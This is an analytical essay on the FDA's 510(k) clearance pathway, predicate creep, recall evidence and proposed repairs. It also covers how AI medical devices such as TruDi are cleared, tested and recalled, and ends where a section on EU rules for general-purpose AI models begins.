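The statute allows no loss, since the new device must be "as safe". In practice, *d* is the largest loss that the company's tests would miss, which can be large for a clinical outcome. A trial would need about 25,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 4.5%, by the usual sample-size formula. Comparing the tenth device directly with the original would take only about 380 in each group, because the gap has grown to five points. Creep is therefore much easier to detect over the whole chain than one step at a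 time, but a 510(k) requires a comparison with the predicate rather than the original.

The 9% figure is a worst case, because engineers usually try to make a device better. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by half a point, the average change would be zero, and the typical drift after ten steps would be about 1.6 points (√10 × 0.5). Doctors might also notice if complications doubled, though they missed the harm that LACC found.

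Real chains of predicates can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestors of 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons use these sheets to reinforce weak tissue, as in a hernia. The typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are too low because the public files did not identify the predicates in 128 cases. According to a summary in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), 97% of the meshes went back to six devices from before 1976.

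A long chain of predicate devices shows how far removed a clearance can be from the devices that began the chain, but it does not prove that safety declined along the way. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, compares the process to a game of telephone, in which the latest device usually works quite differently from the original.

A device's purpose can drift as well as its performance. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines and colleagues, 2010) describes a chain of three diagnostic products:

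1. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested samples for illegal drugs.
2. In 2005 it cleared software that helped to diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug test as the predicate.
3. In 2008 it cleared a test that suggests where a cancer began by comparing the tumour's gene activity with that of 15 common tumours. The predicate was the autoimmune software.

All three are similar in that they use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but the accuracy of a drug test is no evidence of the accuracy of a cancer test, and a wrong answer has very different consequences. The cancer test may still have been accurate, since a 510(k) can include data on the new product's own performance. In that case, though, the data would be the reason to trust it, and the main effect of the resemblance would have been to keep the product out of a stricter route.

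### The ancestry of a failed hip

The best-known chain of devices cleared as equivalent to earlier ones ends with the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket, made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010, the registry of joint replacements for England and Wales showed that surgeons had to operate again on about 13% of patients within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

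*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA files to trace a hip implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. These included 52 socket components and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. The chain began with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because so many patients needed a second operation.

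Gradual creep only partly explains this failure. The original devices were poor, so even a perfect copy would have been a bad hip. DePuy also combined features that no earlier hip had, matching the surface, the metal joint and the size of the ball to different predicates. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". The FDA's ban on split predicates did not cover it, because the ban applies only when a company matches purpose and technology to different devices.

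Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, and the numbers support this. If about 3% of patients normally need a second operation within five years, a trial with roughly 110 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. The trial would also have kept the hip implant off the market for more than five years.

In September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared DePuy's hip, the Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery among patients who had received it. The excess was visible within nine months of the original operation, so Australian surgeons must have been implanting the hip well before the FDA made its decision. If the agency had asked DePuy for registry results from other countries, it might have learned of the problem without waiting for a new trial.

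The hip was also cleared under the exception that lets some older high-risk device types use the 510(k) pathway until the FDA requires premarket approval. At the end of 2012, 19 Class III device types still had that exception, 22 years after Congress told the agency to set a schedule for ending it.

### Predicates with known faults

A company can cite a device as a predicate even after the device's maker has recalled it. The law excludes only devices that the FDA or a court has ruled against, and most recalls are voluntary. In 2012 Shuren said that the law obliged his centre to accept such predicates.

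*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, *JAMA*, January 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In turn, 104 of the 156 devices served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

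Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much wider sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls was associated with an increase of 9.3 percentage points in the chance of a recall (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), which would raise an average device's risk from 11.4% to nearly 21%.

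The second effect is much smaller than the first, but the two are hard to compare because Kadakia and colleagues considered only the most dangerous faults, while Everhart and colleagues included many minor ones. The 44% figure describes devices that later had a serious recall. In the wider sample, only about 6% of devices cited any predicate with an ongoing recall.

Neither study proves that a fault in a predicate causes faults in the devices based on it. Some types of device, such as infusion pumps, are difficult to make safely, and a pump's predicate is usually another pump, so both may be recalled for unrelated reasons. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. Many recalls also result from factory mistakes, which a new manufacturer would not copy. Still, a sixfold difference is large enough that a reviewer should ask why the predicate was recalled and whether the new design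 has the same weakness.

The two research groups drew different conclusions. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's colleagues, said that only Congress could close the loophole, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked with Everhart, defended the pathway as a source of innovation and competition but wanted more guidance on certain kinds of submission, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023).

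### Familiar parts in a new system

A device can fail even if each of its parts has a good record. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave huge overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and several of them died.

The company had reused software from earlier machines, and Kim attributes the deaths to this reuse because nobody had fully checked whether the old software suited the new machine. Kim draws on Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, which reported that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the settings were unsafe. The company left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. One of the faults that caused the overdoses was also in the Therac-20, but the hardware had stopped it from hurting anyone.

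The Therac-20's good record depended on its software and hardware together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments and the hardware fails to catch one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two failures are independent, a patient receives an overdose once in 10 million treatments. A machine with the same software but without that hardware would give an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, a thousand times as often.

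The Therac-25 very probably reached the American market through a 510(k). Kim notes that it belonged to a Class II category, and devices in that class normally take this route. That category still has no special controls, and it also includes a simple clamp that holds a patient's head in place.

Reviewers could have caught the problem if they had applied the 510(k) test strictly. The machine had no hardware to stop the beam if the software made an error, which raised an obvious safety question that did not arise for a machine with independent safeguards. But a reviewer would have asked that question only after looking at what the company had removed, and comparing parts tends to draw attention to what the devices share. Da Vinci's 2005 gynaecology filing had a similar weakness because it stressed familiar instruments.

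Everhart and colleagues found a hint of the same problem across all devices. Recalls were more likely when a company cited more predicates, though the effect was modest, at 1.25 percentage points for each standard deviation in the number of predicates. The link may instead arise because complicated devices need more predicates and break more often.

### How often companies recall cleared devices

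Defenders of the pathway argue that dangerous devices would be common if equivalence were a poor test, and that they are not. Researchers have mostly tried to settle this by counting recalls, but their results seem to contradict one another.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA had put in its highest-risk category. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) pathway and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the others had been exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the process needed reform.

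Deshchenko (2011), reporting on a House hearing in *Legislators put FDA in the hot seat over device approval process*, described Hall's objection that they had counted recalls without dividing by the number of devices. Far more devices go through the 510(k) pathway than through premarket approval, so they will account for most recalls even if each one is very safe. Hall counted 89 serious recalls of cleared devices over the same five years, leaving out counterfeit and sham products, and divided by 19,873, half the number of submissions from 2000 to 2009, to get a rate of 0.45%. Another reply, reported in FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011), put the rate at 0.48%.

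Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Zuckerman and colleagues calculated the share of seriously recalled devices that the FDA had cleared, while Hall calculated the share of cleared devices that had a serious recall. Only Hall's figure indicates how likely a given cleared device is to fail, but only roughly, because Hall used a ten-year average for submissions and did not link each recall to a particular submission.

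*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, checking for recalls up to the end of 2019.

| Study | Devices or recalls counted | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011 | 113 serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Not studied | 71% of them were of cleared devices |
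| Hall, 2011 | Recalls from 2005–2009, against about 19,873 510(k) submissions (five years' worth at the 2000–2009 average) | Not studied | 0.45% |
| Dubin and colleagues, 2021 | 28,246 cleared devices | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Dubin and colleagues, 2021 | 310 devices with premarket approval | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| Everhart and colleagues, 2023 | 35,176 cleared devices | 11.4% (Class I or II) | Not given separately |
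| Dhawan and colleagues, 2026 | 48,376 cleared devices | 11.1% | Not available for all devices |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after allowing for time on the market, a device with premarket approval was 7.3 times as likely as a cleared one to have a Class I recall. Yet cleared devices made up 97% of recalled devices in the study, because they made up 99% of all devices.

The recall rate for devices with premarket approval also depends on the choice of denominator. A company can change an approved device many times by filing supplements, and some researchers seem to have counted each supplement as a separate device. One earlier study counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years and found a serious recall rate of 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 original approvals in ten years and found a rate more than ten times as high.

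This evidence does not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous, because the FDA sends the riskiest products through that route. Pacemakers would have more serious recalls than bandages under any system. To compare the two tests, researchers would need to study similar devices that had gone through different routes, and no one has done this on a large scale.

The record supports the defenders' basic claim. More than 99% of cleared devices had no Class I recall while Dubin and colleagues followed them. At the same rate, about 22 of the 2,886 devices that the FDA had cleared from fiscal 2024 filings by June 2026 would eventually have one.

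Recalls are an incomplete measure of harm, though. Each recalled model counts once, no matter how many units the recall covers. Dhawan and colleagues' examples include one recall of 4,026,287 tissue expanders and another of two lasers. The period Hall studied ended in 2009, so it excludes DePuy's worldwide hip recall the following year. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault in the product, so recalls, like injury reports, would miss the cervical cancers that returned after keyhole surgery.

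### Would stricter review have helped?

Hall attributed 46 of the 89 recalls of cleared devices to problems that arose after the device went on sale, such as manufacturing errors, which no review before sale could have prevented. Fewer than 9% of the recalls might have involved an undiscovered clinical risk. Hall concluded that more clinical trials would prevent very few serious recalls, and that companies should concentrate on quality control.

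Hall disclosed ties to the industry, including working for a coalition concerned with the 510(k) and heading a small device company. A foundation with no stake in the outcome funded the research. The counts come from public records, but Hall personally decided the cause of each recall, and some of those decisions are debatable. Of the 43 recalls that a review before sale might have prevented, 34 involved faulty device or software design. Hall treats these as matters for bench tests and design checks. That may be right, but it supports closer review of design before clearance, which the Institute of Medicine's committee had also suggested.

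Trials also have limits. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of research on American and European device rules, notes that the studies behind premarket approvals may be too small to reveal the faults that led to recalls. Dubin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 27% of the studies supporting approved heart devices were randomised. According to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*, Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most features of a device and its main study did not predict a later recall. They concluded that surveillance after sale was critical.

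Stricter review can also deprive patients of useful improvements, because a small company may drop one if it faces the cost and delay of premarket approval. Repeating an old trial makes little sense when a company has changed only a handle or a battery. The da Vinci Xi was a reasonable candidate for the equivalence pathway. It is unknown how much innovation the pathway encourages overall. The Institute of Medicine's committee looked for evidence and concluded that the information needed to answer the question did not exist.

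The defence is therefore strong for simple devices that change gradually and whose faults show up quickly. It is weak for an implant that fails after several years, a device that combines old parts in a new way, or a tool whose effects depend on the disease. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a 2023 case study of a surgical robot, notes that scholars disagree on whether these problems undermine the whole process or only its use for risky and complex devices. The recall figures fit the second view better.

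### Repairs to the pathway

Since 2011 the FDA has tried to fix the pathway rather than replace it. Its most direct fix has been to close the pathway to some high-risk device types, which a 2012 law let it do by administrative order instead of a full rulemaking. In 2016 the agency required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips like the ASR. Closing the pathway solves the problem completely for the device types it covers, but for these hips it came six years after the ASR was recalled worldwide.

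In November 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of 510(k)s relied on a predicate more than ten years old. It considered publishing a list of the devices concerned to push companies towards newer predicates. The idea has some appeal, because a company that chooses an old predicate can avoid comparison with a better modern device. The law still sets no age limit on predicates.

The evidence does not favour using newer predicates as a remedy. Everhart and colleagues found that devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, by 0.78 percentage points for each standard deviation of age. This may be because old predicates belong to simple, settled types of device. But faults in an older device have also had more time to emerge, and a recent one may still have undiscovered problems. Newer predicates would not stop creep either, since each device would still be compared with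 a recent link in the chain.

The Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which the FDA opened in 2019, handles that problem better. For certain well-understood types of device, the agency publishes fixed performance criteria, and a company can meet those instead of testing its device against a predicate. The company still has to name a predicate to show that the purpose and general technology match. A fixed standard stops losses from adding up because, if the limit is 4.5%, the tenth device must meet it just as the first did. But the FDA must know in advance which measurements matter. It has written criteria for products such as urinary catheters and bone screws, but it would struggle to do the same for a surgical robot, whose results depend on the surgeon and the operation.

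The agency addressed faulty predicates in a draft guidance of September 2023, which it issued together with the draft on clinical data. It advised companies to prefer predicates that:

- the FDA had cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- meet or exceed expected levels of safety and performance;
- have no unresolved safety problems linked to their design or use;
- have had no recall related to their design.

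Limiting the last point to design is sensible, since a factory error in one company's product is little evidence of a problem in another's. A company that followed this advice would avoid many of the predicates that worried Kadakia and colleagues. But guidance does not bind companies even when it is final, and the FDA cannot use it to exclude a predicate that the statute allows. The companion draft on clinical data addresses the missing measurement more directly.

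The European Union has gone further by changing what a claim of equivalence can achieve. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, every manufacturer must evaluate clinical data on its device. It may use data from another product if the two match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, with no clinically significant difference in safety or performance, and if it has enough access to the other product's data to justify the claim.

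The EU's rules are tighter for implants and for devices in its highest-risk class. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's product instead of running its own clinical investigation needs a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's full technical file. The competitor's original clinical evaluation must also have met the regulation's standards. A company in DePuy's position could not have relied on the resemblance alone and would have needed the earlier hip's clinical results, which were bad.

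This is the only repair that generally requires someone to have measured the older product's safety before a new one can rely on its record. It also brings back the problem that Congress wanted to avoid in 1976. Few companies will share their files with a rival, so an established manufacturer can build on its own earlier data while a newcomer has to pay for a trial. The EU has also had to extend its deadlines, giving many older devices in 2023 until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

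## Are AI medical devices being cleared in the same way?

Almost all AI medical devices are cleared through the same 510(k) pathway. The FDA's public list of the AI products it has authorised for sale, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries in its September 4, 2026 version. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for life-science companies, counted 1,553 510(k) clearances (96.2%), 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals among them. Kim earlier counted 1,195 510(k) clearances out of 1,247 devices, or 95.8%. That count matches the July 2025 version of the list, the FDA's first update in ten months, which Lenz (2025) described in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

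That share is typical of medical devices. About 96% of the 510(k)s, De Novo requests and major premarket approval applications that the FDA received in fiscal 2025 were 510(k)s.

The FDA compiles its list of AI medical devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so the list misses some devices, and the agency often adds others long after authorisation. Authorisations have still grown steeply, from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

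About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. A typical one analyses a single kind of scan and measures something or flags a possible disease. Its developer trains a model on thousands of scans labelled by doctors, instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a stroke. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Kim notes that medical models are then "locked", meaning they do not keep learning from new patients.

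### AI devices as predicates

Kim traced the chain of predicates behind WRDensity, a Whiterabbit.ai product that the FDA cleared in 2020. WRDensity uses AI to assess breast density, which matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. The chain goes back to 1991, where the FDA's records for it end, and includes both AI devices and older products without AI. At some point, therefore, the FDA accepted an AI device as equivalent to one that didn't use AI.

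The legal test for such a step would run roughly as follows:

1. **Purpose:** Both products process X-ray images for a doctor, so the intended use can match.
2. **Technology:** One follows rules that a programmer wrote, and the other follows patterns it found in examples. Reviewers must decide whether this raises a different question of safety. "Does the software process the image correctly?" applies to both. "Does it work on women unlike those whose scans trained it?" hardly arose for the older product.
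3. **Performance:** If reviewers settle on the broader question, the company supplies data to show that the new product works as well as the old one.

The second step depends on how reviewers frame the question, as it did for da Vinci.

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues looked up the predicates of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of 168 devices, 159 had come through the 510(k) pathway, and 155 of those had a main predicate named in the public file. There were 141 different predicates, of which 91 were on the FDA's AI list and 50 were not. Some of the 50 may contain AI that the list missed, but comparison with non-AI products still seems to be common.

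Nearly all the predicates (137 of 141) had themselves come through the 510(k) pathway. The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the typical AI predicate for 1.9. Using a recent predicate avoids comparison with an obsolete device, but it gives doctors less time to find faults in the predicate before another company builds on it.

The disease that the software looks for can also change from one product to the next. Harvey (2023) points out in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* that the FDA puts software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays in the same product category as software that looks for aneurysms on head scans. Both do triage by moving suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue.

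Two triage products with the same accuracy can produce different proportions of false alerts if one looks for a rarer disease. Suppose each product catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of healthy patients (its specificity). If 10% of patients have the first product's target disease, 1,000 scans will produce 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If only 1% have the second product's target disease, 1,000 scans will produce 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones. A radiologist would probably learn to ignore the second product.

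### How much testing involves patients?

Researchers have mostly studied this question using the FDA's public summaries, which leave out much of what companies submit. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined every device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to August 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices listed up to 2023. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, also searched for registered trials and published results.

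| Study | Devices | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 505 reported a clinical performance study; 218 stated that there was none; 180 did not say |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 368 gave some details of a study; 6 of the studies were randomised trials |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 (2024 only) | 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 had a linked trial in the public registry; 3 of the trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness |

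For the 510(k) pathway, where the FDA seldom asks for clinical data, 505 out of 903 is a high proportion. But Windecker and colleagues found that only 12 of the AI studies were reported as randomised. Another 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 193 were retrospective, which usually means that the company ran its software on stored scans. The summaries did not give a design for the other 259.

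A retrospective study is a better test of scan-reading software than of a robot. The software produces the same output for a stored scan as for a new one, so a company can test the finished product on hundreds of real cases without risk to anyone. But the result depends heavily on where the scans came from. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 radiology models that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Accuracy fell for 70 of them. The drop was small for about half, but a few lost more than 20%.

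The figure of three devices tested on patient outcomes is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed later trials by companies or hospitals that weren't linked there. Not every product needs a trial that counts deaths, either. For software that outlines an organ on a scan, showing that the outline is right may be enough. The lack of outcome trials matters more for triage and diagnosis software, because an accurate alert helps the patient only if a doctor acts on it in time.

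### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices generally.

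Some later accounts misreported this as companies recalling AI devices twice as often as others. Dubin and colleagues found that 10.7% of all cleared devices had a recall, compared with 6.3% of the AI devices here, although they followed the devices for longer. Short follow-up may also partly explain why the recorded recalls came early. Most AI devices were a few years old in 2024, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

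Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the raw figures for Windecker's 903 devices, but a larger difference in recalls between software sold alone and software built into a machine.

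| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary did not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for several features at once. Devices with hardware still had more than four times the recall rate of software alone (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Devices whose summaries did not mention a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those whose summaries did, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Lee and colleagues had adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. If scanners and monitors are both less likely to have a clinical study and more likely to break, that could account for much of the link they found. The higher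 recall rate for hardware also means that many recalls of AI devices may have little to do with AI.

### Clearing future changes in advance

Developers can improve a model by retraining it on new data, and they may want to do so every few months. Ordinarily, each significant change would need a new 510(k). In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to accept a "predetermined change control plan" instead. The company files the plan with its original submission and sets out:

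- the changes it intends to make;
- how it will make and test them, including the results an update must achieve;
- how the changes could affect the device's benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release any update that stays within the plan and passes the tests it sets out. For example, the maker of a stroke detector might plan to retrain it on images from more brands of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still catches at least 90% of strokes in a set of test scans.

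If the company filed a new 510(k), FDA staff would see the test results before the update went on sale. With a change control plan, they review the method before the updated product exists, and the company evaluates the test results itself.

This could limit predicate creep or make it worse, depending on whether the plan sets a fixed pass mark or only compares each update with the previous version. The 2022 law prevents one kind of drift, because another device can use as its predicate only the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the company changed later under its plan.

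Kim doubts that these plans suit learned models, because a small change in training can have large effects. Developers often update a medical model by resetting its last layers to random numbers and retraining them. When researchers did this repeatedly with BERT, an early language model, changing only the random starting numbers, the resulting versions differed in accuracy by tens of percentage points.

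A company can deal with that by testing every version and discarding the bad ones, but it should not keep using the same test data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 200 scans. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will typically score about 94%. The developer would release it as an improvement even though it is no better than the rest. A good plan therefore has to require fresh test data as well as a pass mark.

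Few companies have used the option so far. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and IntuitionLabs reports 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024 recommends that labels state when a device has such a plan. Otherwise a hospital might not realise that a device it has already evaluated can change without another FDA review.

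### The TruDi navigation system

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in operating rooms, reprinted in full by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years.

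Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had shown the surgeon the wrong instrument position. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two more had strokes after damage to a major artery.

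Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. It also alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and went ahead even though a surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. That surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. Reuters could not verify the claims.

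Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra also said there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25. Integra is right that they cannot prove the AI caused the increase, because MAUDE does not record how often surgeons used TruDi or whether the AI features were on.

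The AI also may not have performed the function that allegedly failed. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points. Most of the reports concern the position of the instruments, which TruDi was already tracking before 2021. The new software could still have interfered with that tracking, much as reused software caused problems in the Therac-25. To find out, investigators would need the system's logs from the operations and a comparison of similar operations with the AI features on and off. A judge has restricted access to some of the evidence in the lawsuits.

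Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One was a complaint that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabeled parts of the fetus. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes it, said the report did not indicate a safety problem. At least 16 others concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm.

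### Does equivalence suit a learned model?

Kim argues that the 510(k) test does not work for AI models because it relies on a connection between how a device is built and what it does. An engineer can measure a catheter's width and work out where it will fit, but can learn far less about a model's behaviour from its design. The same type of network can recognise speech, read handwriting or classify particle collisions, depending on its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points and found that each had learned some features that the others had not. Kim reasons that if two models with the same design can behave differently, having the "same technological characteristics" is no evidence that they are equally safe.

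Kim also objects to the way the FDA sorts devices by purpose. An image analyser that outlines organs with a learned model can fall into the same category as one that only lets the user adjust brightness. Software that listens for snoring and software that assesses a stroke in its first six hours are both in Class II. The five largest categories of AI device contain nearly half the devices on the list, yet none has special controls written for AI.

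Kim overstates parts of the case. Kim contrasts the 1.3% of AI devices that are in Class III with 22% of all reviewed devices. But Kim's total includes about 200 premarket approvals a quarter. The FDA received only 88 original applications and major supplements in all of fiscal 2025, so the 22% must include many smaller changes to devices already approved. Kim also describes the 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements, although the FDA can ask for data.

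The argument about design is much stronger, and other evidence supports it. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that measure plaque in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance does not show that two current products will give comparable measurements. A patient could appear to improve only because the hospital had switched software.

The best defence of the present system is that clearance does not have to rest on resemblance alone. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the product's category, its special controls and the information the company must supply. Reviewers can therefore use the predicate to decide which test to require, and judge the new model's accuracy from its own results. Developers can measure those results easily because most products have one narrow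 task with a known right answer. Unlike a patient with a faulty hip, who cannot check the implant, a doctor also reads the scan and can overrule the software.

That defence is convincing for a product that outlines organs, provided the company tests it on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. It is weaker when it depends on the doctor. Kim cites studies in which correct AI advice improved doctors' decisions, but wrong advice worsened them by much more. Doctors may also use a product in ways nobody tested. For example, if a triage program's alerts usually turn out to be right, they may begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

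Kim's most practical proposal is to keep the 510(k) but amend the statute so that a company could rely on a predicate only if its model performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data not used for training. This would fix much of the weakness without requiring a full clinical trial for every product. However, it would work only where the predicate performs the same task, and a good score against a poor predicate would still prove little. Kim would prefer to regulate medical AI more like drugs, whose effects researchers also must discover by testing, or to create a new FDA centre for it.

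### FDA policy in 2026

The FDA still regulates AI under its device rules, but it now applies them to fewer borderline products. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on clinical decision support (software that advises doctors about a patient). This guidance helps determine which software counts as a regulated device. A product that is not a regulated device does not need clearance, so it does not need a predicate.

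The FDA later rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software developer, for an alternative pathway for certain radiology AI devices. Two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital criticised the decision in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, published by RealClearHealth. They disclose ties to the company through board service and research. They argue that the FDA is too strict before devices are sold and should rely more on monitoring afterwards. They cite a review which found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States.

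More monitoring would require more staff, and the FDA has lost many of its specialists. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit left after cuts in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesman said the agency still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting. The FDA also lists AI among its guidance priorities for this fiscal year.

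Broader models will be harder to compare with older devices. A review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 found no large language models, according to IntuitionLabs. But in 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can be used abroad to identify 124 findings, but the FDA has authorised it for only five. Kim would let the agency refuse clearance when a model can do more than its stated use. That would prevent doctors from relying on the untested findings, but it could also deny patients the five tested ones, even though the company could switch the others off.

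## Do the rules for general-purpose AI models allow approval by equivalence?

The European Union's rules allow it in a limited form. Developers of the most advanced models can skip outside testing for a particular danger if the new model is about as safe as one already accepted. This rule avoids several weaknesses of the 510(k) pathway. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and no regulator has to agree before release. California's law has no such exemption. It requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and largely lets the developer decide what that means.

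### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

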